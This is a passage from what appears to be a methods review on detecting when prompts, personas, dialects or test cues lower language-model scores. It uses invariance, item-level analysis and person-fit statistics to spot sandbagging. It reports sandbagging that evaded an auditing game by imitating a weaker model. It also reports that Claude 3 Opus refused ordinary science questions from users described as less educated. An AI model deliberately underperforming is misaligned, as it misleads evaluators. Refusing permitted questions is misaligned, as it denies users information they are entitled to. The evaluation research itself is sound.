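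The experimenters also assigned people to conditions at random, which supplied the identifying assumption that average ability should be the same in each condition, apart from chance. Wicherts and colleagues could therefore test whether the estimated average ability of each sex or ethnic group was equal across conditions. Running one model twice, by contrast, makes the weights identical.

In one experiment, 283 psychology students in Amsterdam took four arithmetic subtests. Beforehand, some read that women score lower on the test, some read that the sexes score equally, and some read nothing about sex. On Number Series, the most difficult subtest, women averaged 7.60 after reading nothing about sex and 5.62 after reading that women score lower. Men averaged 8.52 and 9.22 in the same two conditions. An ordinary comparison of averages detected the women's drop but not the men's gain. The factor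 model detected both, probably because it used the other subtests to account for differences in ability. Men's and women's scores met the full requirements of invariance when students read nothing about sex, but not when they read that women score lower.

Wicherts and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment by O'Brien and Crandall (2003) that shows both gains and losses. On an easy mathematics test, women reminded of the stereotype averaged 8.18, and women told that the test showed no sex differences averaged 6.37. On a difficult test, the reminded women averaged 6.81 and the others 7.99. Adding the two scores would have shown only a small gain for the reminded women. In their invariance analysis, Wicherts and colleagues compared the reminded women with men and found that both tests worked differently for the women. But there were only three tests, so once the model allowed two of them to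 work differently between the groups, the estimated gap in ability between the sexes depended entirely on the third.

A third experiment, with 295 Dutch secondary-school students, found no significant drop in the average scores of minority students. In the threat condition, the booklet labelled the tests as intelligence tests, and students answered questions about their ethnic background first. Among minority students in that condition, general ability explained about 0.1% of the variation in scores on the numerical test, compared with 30% in the other groups. Wicherts and colleagues suggest that the threat slightly helped weaker students and hurt stronger ones, leaving the average unchanged. If so, the numerical test no longer measured ability in that group, and comparing averages would not have revealed this.

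That result rests on 73 students and on a parameter that the researchers singled out because it fitted worst. *The uniformity of stereotype threat* (2022) later tested whether earlier performance changes the effect of the threat. Correlations between earlier performance and test scores were similar across conditions, which counts against the explanation that strong and weak students react in opposite ways. The paper also suggests that earlier findings of this kind may be false positives.

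Wicherts and colleagues acknowledge the identification problem. They note that if stereotype threat lowered the ability itself, its effect on each subtest would be proportional to that subtest's loading, and invariance could hold despite the lower scores. They considered this unlikely because stereotype threat seemed to affect some tasks much more than others. There is no such reason to expect task-specific effects when a language model is instructed to play a weak student.

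In *Effects of the Testing Situation on Item Responding*, Stark, Chernyshenko and colleagues (2001) compared job applicants, who had a stake in the result, with people who were not applying for a job. Both groups answered a personality questionnaire. The researchers found DIF between the two situations and interpreted it as evidence that applicants faked their answers. This is the nearest human parallel to a model that answers differently when a result has consequences, though applicants try to look better, whereas sandbagging lowers a model's score. The study is also weaker than an experiment, because applicants may differ from non-applicants in ways that the matching fails to capture.

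### Later doubts about stereotype threat

The human effect now looks much smaller than it did in 2005, at least for women and mathematics. A well-known experiment with 45 women found that the threat lowered their scores by 0.82 standard deviations. The *Registered Replication Report* by Stoevenbelt and colleagues repeated the experiment eight times with 1,502 participants, and the difference among the 822 women was 0.006 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.14). *On the Limits of Contextual Malleability in Cognitive Performance*, a commentary on the replication, argues that brief changes of context often have smaller and less general effects than researchers first assumed.

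The psychologist Mary Murphy disagrees. In *The Report of Stereotype Threat's Demise Has Been Greatly Exaggerated*, she argues that the theory predicts lower scores only when people feel the threat, the stakes are high and the test is very hard, and that many studies did not meet these conditions. She adds that a forthcoming meta-analysis finds a persistent effect for Black test-takers. Earlier evidence is mixed. Only 78 of the 181 effects in one meta-analysis were statistically significant, according to *Protocol for a meta-analysis of stereotype threat in African Americans*.

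These doubts are about the size of an effect in humans, and the logic of using conditions as groups does not depend on that size. But they weaken the 2005 experiments as evidence that invariance tests find real effects, since some of what the tests detected may have been chance. Evaluators of language models can repeat an experiment far more cheaply than psychologists can, so they have less reason to rely on one small sample.

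### A workable design

A good design gives every item to the model in every context. It needs at least three contexts: the plain prompt, the suspect prompt, and a neutral control that changes the wording without giving the model any reason to do worse. If the suspect prompt adds a sentence saying this is a safety evaluation, the control could add a sentence of similar length saying the questions cover several subjects. The control must also meet the conditions *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* sets for prompt variants, such as an unchanged task and answer format. A drop in performance that also appears under the control is ordinary prompt sensitivity.

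Each context needs several wordings, because a particular wording may have an effect of its own. Each item needs several answers under each wording, because a model that samples its words can get a question right once and wrong the next time. With 500 items, three contexts, five wordings per context and four answers per item under each wording, the experiment requires 30,000 answers. The evaluator should alternate between contexts during the run, in case the provider updates the model partway through.

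Repeated answers also make an item-by-item analysis possible for one model. In the 100-item example, 20 answers per item in each context would give a standard error of roughly 0.7 to 0.9 for the shift in one item's log-odds. A shift of 3 would stand out, but a shift of 0.56 would be visible only in the average over many items. At a temperature of zero, repeated answers are nearly identical and add little, so the variation has to come from changes in wording.

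Repeated answers to an item do not count as extra items. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluation results, warns that treating them as independent understates the standard error. With 20 answers to each of the 100 items, there would be 2,000 answers per context. Treating all of them as independent gives a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points for the 12-point drop in the context that makes 20 items harder. The correct figure is about 2.8, because another sample of 100 items might contain more or fewer of the affected kind.

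*DRBENCHER* (2026) avoids this error by taking a majority vote over three runs of each question before applying McNemar's test. But with many runs, a majority vote would count an item as right in both contexts even if the model's accuracy on it fell from 95% to 60%. It is better to calculate the model's accuracy on each item in each context and analyse the differences. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends such paired item differences whenever researchers reuse items across conditions.

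### A model with context and item effects

A single regression can estimate the average effect of a context and its effect on each item:

log-odds of a right answer = αⱼ + (β + ζⱼ)S + (κ + νⱼ)N + u

S is 1 in the suspect context, N is 1 in the neutral control, and both are 0 under the plain prompt. αⱼ is the model's starting level on item j. It combines ability, difficulty and discrimination, which don't need to be separated when there is only one model. β is the average effect of the suspect context, and ζⱼ (zeta) is how far item j departs from that average. κ and νⱼ are the corresponding terms for the control, and u accounts for the particular wording. The effect of interest is β − κ.

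Medical researchers use the same structure. *Item-Level Heterogeneous Treatment Effects of Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors (SSRIs) on Depression* (2024) estimates the average effect of antidepressants across a set of symptom questions and how far the effect on each question differs from that average. The paper describes these differences as equivalent to uniform DIF caused by the treatment. Their standard deviation measures how much the treatment effect varies across questions.

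Defining ζⱼ as a departure from the average fixes the value of k by convention, which can mislead. If 20 of 100 items become harder by 3, the average effect β is −0.6. The 20 items have a ζ of −2.4, and the 80 unchanged items have a ζ of +0.6, which wrongly suggests that the context made them easier. The evaluator should therefore look at the total effect on each item, β + ζⱼ, which is −3 for the 20 items and 0 for the rest.

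The SSRI paper also warns about cases where an item's difficulty is correlated with the size of the treatment's effect on it. If a context mainly harms performance on hard items, an analysis of total scores may suggest that the context affects strong and weak test-takers differently, when the difference lies in the items. Only an item-level analysis can distinguish these two explanations.

With several models, the evaluator should let the context effect differ between them. Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B reacted very differently to Cacioli's instruction to underperform. *Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes* (2025) simulated an experiment in which a treatment raised a hidden trait by an average of 2 units. An item response model that assumed the same effect for everyone gave substantially biased estimates once individual effects had a standard deviation of 1. For average scores,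 Mandujano Reyes (2026) offers a simpler starting point in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, a method that treats questions as random effects. It gives the same answer as the paired analysis for two models and extends to any number of models. It can also be used to compare contexts instead of models.

### Reading the results

To conclude that a context makes no practical difference, the evaluator needs an equivalence margin, the largest change that would not matter, and should set it before seeing the answers. With a margin of two percentage points, the 90% confidence interval for the change must lie entirely between −2 and 2. If the marks on 20% of items differ by chance between two contexts with no real difference between them, the evaluator needs about 4,300 items, each answered once per context, for an 80% chance of showing equivalence.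 With ten answers per item in each context, about 430 items would be enough, provided the context affects no item.

The spread of the item effects needs a margin too, because large effects in opposite directions can average out to a small one. The table applies when the evaluator has checked the scoring and measured the change against the neutral control.

| Average change | Effects on items | What the evaluator may conclude |
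|---|---|---|
| Drop beyond the margin | About equal in log-odds | The context lowers performance broadly. The answers cannot separate lower ability from harder items, but the unchanged weights rule out lost knowledge. |
| Drop beyond the margin | Concentrated in some items | Either selective suppression or a context that garbles those items. The evaluator should read the items and try elicitation on that topic. |
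| Within the margin | Large, in both directions | Gains and losses cancel. The totals match but do not measure the same thing. |
| Within the margin | All small, with narrow intervals | This context does not suppress performance relative to the control. Both contexts may still suppress it equally. |
| Interval extends beyond the margin on either side of zero | Any | The average effect is undecided, and the evaluator needs more items or more answers. |

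The paired comparison is enough to show whether mentioning testing lowers the total score. But an evaluator who wants to base a safety decision on an unchanged score also needs the item effects, because only they can distinguish a mention that changes nothing from one that lowers scores on a dangerous topic and raises the others enough to offset the loss.

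## How far persona, register and framing lower scores

Estimating a context's effect on every item can take tens of thousands of answers, so an evaluator needs some reason to expect that the context matters. Studies of personas, dialects and user descriptions report anything from no effect to a drop of more than 25 points. A paired comparison can measure a drop of any size in the total score, but a measurement model is worth the extra work when a context affects some items much more than others.

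### Expert personas

Guides to prompt writing often recommend telling a model that it is an expert. In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested this advice on nine open models from the Gemma-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The models answered 21,575 questions from 27 tasks in mathematics, reasoning and factual knowledge, with and without an expert persona. Depending on the model and the type of expert, the persona raised the score or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of the tasks. But when told it was a narrowly specialised expert, Gemma-2-27B scored significantly lower on 22% of the tasks and significantly higher on only half as many.

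In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) found that MMLU accuracy fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with a very short expert persona and 66.3% with a detailed one, drops of about 0.17 and 0.25 in log-odds. Accuracy fell in all four subject groups they examined. Across the six models in the study, those with more training in following system prompts lost more accuracy.

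Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona switches a model into following instructions at the expense of recalling facts. Their results also fit the simpler explanation that a longer prompt lowers scores, since the longer persona lowered them more. The natural control would be neutral text of the same length as the persona.

The same kind of prompt can also change how often a model refuses to answer. Hu and colleagues found that a "Safety Monitor" persona raised the refusal rate on JailbreakBench, a set of prompts designed to get harmful replies from models, from 53.2% to 70.9%. They also built PRISM, a system that learns to apply a persona only where it helps.

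The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The personas in *Principled Personas* were mostly single sentences, such as a statement that the model is an expert in biology, and their effect also varied by subject. Expert personas tended to help or have no effect in history, but to hurt or have no effect in physics and engineering, and this pattern was similar across models. Averaging over subjects would partly cancel these effects.

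### Names, colours and levels of education

Luz de Araujo and colleagues also tested personas that should not affect scores, giving the model one of twelve names, such as Gustavo or Yumi, or one of six favourite colours. In the worst case, accuracy fell by almost 30 percentage points. They measured sensitivity on each task by comparing the lowest-scoring persona with no persona. Colours made a significant difference on 14% of tasks for Qwen2.5-3B and on 59% for Llama-3.1-70B, and larger models were not reliably less sensitive.

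Picking the worst of several scores exaggerates the effect. If none of the twelve names mattered, an ordinary test at the 5% level could still place the lowest of the twelve scores significantly below the baseline on up to a quarter of the tasks. For six colours, the figure is up to 14%. Chance could therefore explain the result for Qwen2.5-3B, but the result for Llama-3.1-70B is far higher than chance could produce. A regression that averaged over the personas instead of picking the worst also found a significant drop for names and colours.

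Some of the largest drops may come from scoring, because software extracted the answers by searching for fixed patterns. Even so, an evaluator should check how much an irrelevant detail such as "your favourite colour is green" lowers a score before attributing a drop under "struggling student" to the meaning of that persona.

Models scored slightly higher with more educated personas, as expected. On a six-level scale from uneducated to graduate level, each step up added 0.7 points on average, or about 3.5 points from bottom to top. The effect was clearest in the largest Llama and Gemma models. Luz de Araujo and colleagues count this as a success because a persona is supposed to shape what the model does, but an evaluator looking for hidden ability would count the same difference as suppression.

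Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) found in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* that giving models personas produced negligible and mostly random differences in MMLU scores. Signs of bias were stronger when the models graded a user's answer, and pronounced when they gave advice on negotiating a salary. A persona can therefore affect a model's judgement of people without noticeably changing its exam score. But total scores would also show small, random differences if each persona changed many answers from right to wrong and about as many from wrong to right.

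### A gap of half a point and a quarter of the answers

The reading-comprehension experiment in *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* shows how much a total score can obscure. It tested 42 models, from Llama 2 to GPT-5.5, on 793 multiple-choice questions under four prompts: one with no persona, and three that cast the model as a weak, average or good student taking a Cambridge English test. The good student's average lead of 0.56 points over the weak one, mentioned earlier, corresponds to 0.034 in log-odds, less than a tenth of the smallest difference that ETS classes as more than negligible for a single item. Only 8 of the 42 models had scores that rose from the weak to the average to the good student.

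Yet a median of 23% of answers differed between the personas. Some of these changes were from one wrong option to another, which leaves the mark unchanged, so the overlap in errors better shows how many marks changed. The researchers divided the number of questions a model missed under both the weak and the good persona by the number it missed under either, and the median was 0.57.

Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 questions right under each persona, with an overlap of 0.57. It misses about 145 questions under both personas, 55 only as the weak student and 55 only as the good one. The 55 losses and 55 gains cancel, so the scores are identical even though the persona changes whether the model gets 110 of the questions right.

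However, the experiment does not show that the personas' content caused the changes. The personas may have changed answers simply because they changed the prompt. The models ran at temperature zero, which rules out most random sampling, but each persona had only one wording. In the example, 55 of the 800 correct answers became wrong, or about 7%. Thakur and colleagues found that 11.7% of correct answers became wrong after a change in white space, though they used different models and questions.

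Another check also suggests that the model was not really simulating weak and good readers. If it were, the personas should make the most difference on questions that separate weak from good human readers. The correlation between a question's persona effect and how well it separates human readers was −0.04, and its confidence interval included zero.

A few models reacted more strongly than the average suggests. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 91.8% with no persona, 88.9% as the good student and 83.2% as the weak one, so about a third of its 8.6-point drop also appeared with the good-student role. GPT-5.5 stayed between 96.0% and 96.3% throughout. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored higher as a weak student (22.1%) than with no persona (14.1%). Both figures are below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that many replies contained no answer the software could read and that the persona happened to improve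 their format.

### Obeying a role or losing ability

A model that gets questions wrong while playing a weak student may be following the prompt. In that case, the evaluator can remove the role or instruct the model to answer as well as it can. If the model is instead attempting to answer correctly but the prompt interferes with its problem-solving, that instruction may not help.

Sarapat, Ruangtanusak and colleagues (2026), in *When a Kindergartener Solves Calculus*, built a test that helps to separate the two. Three small open reasoning models answered 1,568 four-option questions in six roles, from kindergartener to university teacher. The questions came from real examinations, split equally among elementary school, middle school, high school and British A-levels. A middle-school student, for example, should be able to answer questions up to middle-school level ("in-role") but not those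 from high school or A-levels ("above-role").

Naming the role hardly changed the scores. Gemma-4-E4B scored 89.0% without a role and averaged 88.4% with one, Qwen3.5-4B went from 91.6% to 91.5%, and OLMo-3-7B-Think went from 85.9% to 85.3%. Models given the role of a kindergartener did about as well as those given the role of a university teacher. They often sounded like the role they were given but solved problems far too hard for it. Two larger Gemma models behaved the same way.

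Sarapat and colleagues then made the limits explicit. One prompt told the model to reply "idk" to anything beyond its role. Another, called Injection, listed strict limits and supplied the opening of the model's reply as a reminder of the role. The table gives accuracy averaged over the roles.

| Model | Prompt | In-role questions | Above-role questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | role only | 93% | 90% |
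| Qwen3.5-4B | "idk" allowed | 92% | 43% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | role only | 91% | 84% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | "idk" allowed | 79% | 37% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | role only | 88% | 81% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | "idk" allowed | 88% | 80% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | Injection | 51% | 25% |

Qwen's accuracy seems to have dropped because it followed its assigned role. In log-odds, its accuracy fell by about 2.4 on questions the role should not be able to answer and by less than 0.2 on the others. The scoring counts "idk" as wrong, so much of the drop is probably open abstention, which anyone reading the replies would notice. Gemma's results were similar, but it also lost accuracy on some questions within its role.

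OLMo did not respond to the role until the Injection prompt, when its performance fell nearly everywhere, by about 2.0 in log-odds on in-role questions and 2.6 on the rest. A judge model's coherence rating for its reasoning fell from 1.86 to 1.04 on a scale from 0 to 2. A model that was only following the role would still have answered elementary questions correctly as a high-school student, so interference better explains much of this drop. Adding a description of what each role should know brought in-role accuracy back up to 68%, which suggests that the earlier prompt had also not made the limits of each role's knowledge clear enough for OLMo.

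The models complied less when the prompt asked them to hide what they were doing. One version told them to guess at random on any question above their role's level. Perfect compliance would have lowered accuracy on those questions to 25%, but Gemma scored 67%, Qwen 73% and OLMo 79%. Sarapat and colleagues warn that training models to stay within a role's limits could make strategic underperformance easier.

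Which items a model does worse on is therefore good evidence about the cause of a drop, provided the evaluator has labelled the items in advance. A model obeying a limited role suppresses only the abilities outside the role's known limits, and an item-level analysis can detect this. The expert personas on MMLU are easier to classify, because an expert should do better and so a lower score cannot be obedience. A drop cannot be obedience either when the persona is given a favourite colour. The 3.5-point difference between uneducated and graduate personas may or may not be obedience. The same is true of the 2.5-point drop that Cacioli measured when Llama-3-8B played a struggling undergraduate, if it was more than chance.

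### Dialect

Register is harder to study than persona, because changing it usually means rewriting the question. Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, did this with software that applies grammatical rules. In its version of African American English, "She is always studying" becomes "She always be studying". They converted the questions in MMLU, SciQ (school science questions) and BoolQ (yes-or-no questions from Google searches) into six varieties of English. The answer options, supporting texts and control questions stayed in standard American English. They tested Gemma 2B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o-mini.

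Overall scores fell modestly. Singaporean English generally lowered them the most, by 3.1 to 5.6 points on BoolQ, 1.6 to 2.6 on SciQ and 0 to 2.8 on MMLU across the three models. Pan and colleagues focus instead on the drop among questions that the model had answered correctly in standard English. They reason that a question a model cannot answer in either version shows little about unequal treatment. Measured this way, the drops are far larger, up to 21.6 points.

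The two sets of figures are enough to calculate how many answers changed in each direction. The table gives the results for MMLU in Singaporean English, where the Singaporean English questions are nearly the same set as the standard ones. All columns except the last show percentages of all questions.

| Model | Right in standard English | Right in Singaporean English | Lost | Gained | Drop among questions first answered correctly |
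|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 34.1 | 34.1 | 7.4 | 7.4 | 21.6 points |
| Mistral 7B | 61.3 | 58.5 | 6.2 | 3.4 | 10.1 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.5 | 68.7 | 8.0 | 5.2 | 11.2 points |

Gemma 2B has the largest conditional drop but no overall drop. It went from right to wrong on 7.4% of the questions and from wrong to right on another 7.4%. The conditional drop covers only questions the model had earlier answered correctly, so it leaves out the gains.

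### Why conditioning on earlier success exaggerates a drop

Suppose a model knows the answers to 20 of 100 four-option questions and guesses at the other 80. It should get about 40 right, 20 of them by luck. If it answers the same 100 questions again, worded identically, and makes fresh guesses, it should again get about 40 right. But it should get only about 25 of the original 40 right again: the 20 it knows and 5 of the 20 it guessed. Accuracy on those 40 questions has fallen from 100% to 62.5%, although neither the model nor the questions changed.

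The selected questions start at 100% by construction, so any instability in the answers can only lower the score, an effect called regression to the mean. It is worst for weak models because more of their right answers are lucky. Gemma 2B's 34% on MMLU, for example, is not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Even if a model doesn't choose at random but slightly prefers B to C for no good reason, a small change of wording can switch its answer, just as a new random guess could.

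An evaluator can keep the conditioning and remove most of the bias by adding a second standard run with slightly changed wording. The evaluator uses the first run to select the questions and the second to set the baseline. In the example, the baseline would be 62.5% instead of 100%, and only a dialect score below 62.5% would count as a drop. A simpler alternative is to report losses and gains side by side.

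Part of the overall drop in the dialect study also comes from comparing different questions. The software changed only 6,772 MMLU questions for Chicano English, whereas the standard score covers 11,672. GPT-4o-mini scored 71.5% on the larger set in standard English and 65.4% on the Chicano version of the smaller one, an apparent drop of 6.1 points. But on the smaller set, it still correctly answered 95.2% of the questions it had got right in standard English. Its standard score on those 6,772 questions was therefore at most 68.7% (65.4 divided by 0.952), and the drop on the same questions was at most 3.3 points.

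Analyzing single grammatical rules is more useful for finding which items a dialect affects. A rule such as replacing "you" with "y'all" can only affect questions that contain "you", so an evaluator can label the exposed questions before seeing any answers. Pan and colleagues found 20 rules with significant drops, nine of which occur in more than one dialect. Three of the rules, each applied alone, reproduced at least 45% of the full dialect's loss on the questions they changed. These shares are calculated from questions that were originally answered correctly, so they also include the changes that any rewording would cause.

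### Larger drops from freer translation

*EnDive* (Gupta, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to translate 12 benchmarks into five English dialects, guided by a few examples of each. Native speakers rated a sample of the translations highly. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-v3 and Llama-3-8B mostly scored lower on the translations than in standard English, sometimes much lower. When DeepSeek-v3 answered GSM8K questions directly, its score fell from about 89% to between 51% and 61%, depending on the dialect. The drop was much smaller with step-by-step reasoning, from about 90% to between 77% and 87%.

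Other results look more like faults in the test. On a task that asks which noun a pronoun refers to, DeepSeek-v3 fell from about 82% to 55% in four of the five dialects. In its usual form this is a yes-or-no task, so 55% is close to guessing. These drops are the largest in the research on dialect, but they are also the hardest to attribute to dialect, because a translation that rearranges the sentence or changes the pronoun could easily make the stored answer wrong. On one set of programming problems, with step-by-step reasoning, the same model scored 83% to 87% in the dialects and 74% in standard English. Dialect itself is unlikely to help a model write Python. Gupta and colleagues removed translations that were too similar to the original, so the dialect versions may also cover a different mix of questions.

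### Writing style

Truong, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking*, used personas to rewrite the questions instead of giving the personas to the model under test. A language model rephrased each prompt as 1,200 characters might write it, made by combining each of 100 basic characters with each of 12 traits, such as an age group, a native language or a level of education. Ten open models then answered questions about conversations (CoQA), common-sense questions (CosmosQA) and data-science programming problems (DS-1000).

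The control was the same model's rephrasing of the question in standard American English. This is a better control than the original question because it removes the effect of rephrasing itself. Two models checked that each version still contained the information needed for the answer, and agreed in about 85% of cases. Different questions passed this check for different personas, so Truong and colleagues sorted the questions into ten groups by difficulty and reweighted the results to give every persona the same mix of difficulty. The Chicano English comparison needed this kind of adjustment.

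The reported average gaps between the best and worst quarters of personas are 20 percentage points on CoQA, 11 on CosmosQA and 28 on DS-1000. The figures for individual models suggest that these are relative changes, not percentage points. Qwen-3-32B, for example, fell five points on CosmosQA, from 78% to 73%, and six on DS-1000, from 18% to 12%. Selection also explains part of the gap, because the same results were used to rank the personas and to measure the difference between them.

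Consistency between models is stronger evidence. On CoQA, personas that lowered one model's score tended to lower the others' too, with a correlation of 0.84. The correlation was 0.44 on DS-1000 and 0.07 on CosmosQA, where the differences between personas may be little more than noise. Fourteen personas scored in the bottom quarter for at least six of the ten models on all three benchmarks. Between 7% and 20% of personas did so on each benchmark, so if the benchmarks were unrelated, about one to three personas would have done so on all three.

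Nine of the fourteen had the trait "less than high school-educated", and four were elderly. Their prompts used simpler sentences and more expressions of uncertainty. But a vague question is harder for any reader, and a shared flaw in the rewriting would lower every model's score. We would expect the high correlation on CoQA if some of the rewritten questions had become harder. It shows that writing style can have a consistent effect, but not whether the cause is how models treat informal writers or how a language model imitates them.

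### Users who seem less educated or less fluent

A model can also change its answers because of who seems to be asking. Poole-Dayan and colleagues placed a short biography of the user before each question, without changing the question, and used a control with no biography. They tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B, all from 2024, in four runs on 1,000 questions from SciQ and 817 from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. In one experiment, the biographies differed in education and country, but those for the same country had very similar wording. The table gives the percentage correct on SciQ.

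| Model | No biography | US, highly educated | US, less educated | Iran, highly educated | Iran, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3-8B | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |

Claude showed the clearest user effect in any of these studies. Changing only the Iranian user's education lowered its score by 25.5 points on SciQ and about 11 on TruthfulQA. GPT-4's scores hardly changed in this experiment, although in another its SciQ score was two to three points lower with less educated users.

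Llama's drop has little to do with education. It lost 21 points when the biography described a highly educated American, more than when it described a less educated one, and on TruthfulQA it scored higher with most of the biographies than with none. When the biographies of highly educated users came from real doctoral students' web pages, Llama scored between 89% and 91% on SciQ, with no drop. The style or format of the generated biographies evidently lowered its score. A biography with no information about education or origin would have been a useful control.

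The same problem weakens the comparison between real and invented users. People wrote the biographies of the highly educated users in that experiment, while GPT-4 helped write those of the less educated users. Llama's 14-point drop with the less educated users could therefore be due to their education or to who wrote the biographies.

Some of Claude's missing answers were refusals. It declined to answer an average of 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users across both benchmarks, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. In some cases it explained that it didn't want to risk misleading the user because of their background, but it answered the same question correctly for someone else. Its refusals clustered in topics such as nuclear power, anatomy, weapons and drugs, which makes this selective suppression. It isn't obedience, because nobody had asked Claude to play a role,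 and it isn't inability. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings may have taught models to withhold information from users whom it might mislead.

### Cues that the model is being tested

For safety evaluations, the most important context is a hint that the model is taking a test. Two experiments described earlier include such a hint, but both combine it with something stronger. Cacioli's adds an instruction to underperform, and the one from *Lessons from a Chimp* adds the threat of losing deployment. Neither isolates the effect of recognising a test when nothing depends on the result.

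Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, come closer to isolating it, but they measured gender bias rather than ability. They gave six open models phrases such as "a person with long hair" and recorded how likely the models were to continue with "he", "she" or "they". The prompts varied in whether they were open sentences or test questions with a slot for the answer, and in whether they mentioned gender.

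The size of the effect is half the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities of "he", "she" and "they". If "he" fell from 60% to 30%, "they" rose from 10% to 40% and "she" stayed at 30%, the shift would be 0.3. A shift of 0 means no change, and 1 means a complete reversal. The average shift was about 0.5 for most models. As prompts more closely resembled a test of gender bias, the probability of "they" rose and that of "he" fell.

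Gao and Kreiss call this "testing mode" behaviour, but say they do not mean a distinct internal state. Their manipulation is also broader than a cue, because asking for the "gendered pronoun" that comes to mind, instead of the word, changes the task. The result shows that test-like wording can move a model's answers a long way towards the socially approved option. Pronoun choices have no right answer, however, so the shift can't be converted into points on a capability test. It also doesn't indicate whether scores would rise or fall, since a model that recognised a capability test might equally well take more care.

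### Total-score drops, item-level changes and null results

Several studies belong in more than one row of this table, because a persona can leave the total alone and still change many answers.

| Kind of result | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Lower total score | Expert personas on MMLU (Hu and colleagues); less educated users with Claude 3 Opus (Poole-Dayan and colleagues); most dialect versions (Pan and colleagues, Gupta and colleagues); some writing styles (Truong and colleagues); names and colours on some tasks (Luz de Araujo and colleagues) |
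| Changes in particular items | Explicit limits on a role (Sarapat and colleagues); dialect, with losses and gains on different questions (Pan and colleagues); weak and good readers (the reading-comprehension study) |
| Little or no change in the total | Personas on MMLU (Sorokovikova and colleagues); naming a school role (Sarapat and colleagues); weak and good readers, on average (the reading-comprehension study); expert personas on most tasks (Luz de Araujo and colleagues) |

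The strongest reason to use a measurement model is in the second row, especially the roles with explicit limits, where scores dropped more than ten times as much on one labelled set of questions as on the other. The lower totals give little reason to use one. Most of those drops are a few points, the large ones are limited to particular models or have doubtful controls, and a paired comparison would detect them all. The drops also vary too much between models for an evaluator to apply one model's correction to another.

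None of the comparisons in the table matches models on ability, and most don't need to, because the same model answers in both contexts. Truong and colleagues balance question difficulty, which is a different adjustment. Pan and colleagues condition on a correct answer, which selects questions by a single noisy mark and does not estimate ability.

The reading-comprehension study already has the data for a measurement-invariance analysis, with about 133,000 answers from 42 models to 793 questions under four prompts. An analyst could estimate how much the weak-student persona shifts scores on each question and check whether the same questions shift in different models. If they do, the persona changes how those questions work. If the affected questions differ from model to model, the 23% is probably ordinary sensitivity to wording.

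## Whether answer patterns reveal deliberate underperformance

The studies of personas, dialects and user descriptions compared a suspect context with one in which the model presumably performed as well as it could. An evaluator who suspects deliberate underperformance may not have that second context for comparison. A model that always detects when it is being tested can underperform on every prompt the evaluator tries, leaving only one set of poor answers as evidence.

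Researchers disagree about how much a model's answers can reveal about deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that some kinds of sandbagging leave a pattern of right and wrong answers that an honest model would rarely produce. But in an auditing game run by Taylor and colleagues, answers alone did not reveal the sandbagging because the models imitated a weaker model.

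### Person-fit and the l_z statistic

While DIF analysis compares groups of test-takers on one item, person-fit analysis measures how plausible one test-taker's whole pattern of answers is, given their estimated ability. Testing organisations use it to look for fraud and careless answering. For example, a candidate who fails easy questions but gets the hardest ones right may have copied some answers. Person-fit analysis needs no second group or context, but the analyst must already know each item's difficulty and discrimination from other test-takers' answers.

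The most popular measure is l_z. Let Xᵢ be 1 if the answer to item i is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let Pᵢ be the chance of a right answer at the test-taker's ability. The log-likelihood of the whole pattern is

l = Σ [Xᵢ ln Pᵢ + (1 − Xᵢ) ln(1 − Pᵢ)]

The analyst subtracts the value expected at that ability and divides by the standard deviation. Sinharay (2026), in *Simplicity Above Elegance*, writes the result in a form that is easier to interpret:

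l_z = Σ (Xᵢ − Pᵢ)wᵢ / √(Σ wᵢ²Pᵢ(1 − Pᵢ)), where wᵢ = ln(Pᵢ / (1 − Pᵢ))

The weight w is positive for items the test-taker should find easy and negative for hard ones, so failing an easy item and passing a hard one both lower l_z. An item with a 50% chance of success has a weight of zero and does not affect l_z.

Suppose a test has five items that a model should get right 90% of the time and five that it should get right 10% of the time. All three patterns below have the same total score:

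| Easy items right | Hard items right | Total | l_z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | −1.05 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | −3.16 |

Under the Rasch model, the three patterns also lead to the same estimate of ability. Only l_z separates them.

In practice the analyst has to estimate ability from the same answers, and the estimate partly adapts to whatever pattern they form. This makes l_z vary less than a standard normal variable, so the usual cutoffs flag too few test-takers. Snijders published a correction in 2001, and Sinharay derives it in a simpler way. The corrected variance under the square root is

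Σ wᵢ²Pᵢ(1 − Pᵢ) − Var(θ̂) × (Σ P′ᵢwᵢ)²

where Var(θ̂) is the variance of the ability estimate and P′ᵢ is the slope of the item's curve at that ability. On a 100-item Rasch test where a strong model has a 90% chance on 80 items and a 50% chance on the other 20, the variance falls from 34.8 to 14.2. An l_z of −1.3, which looks unremarkable, becomes −2.0.

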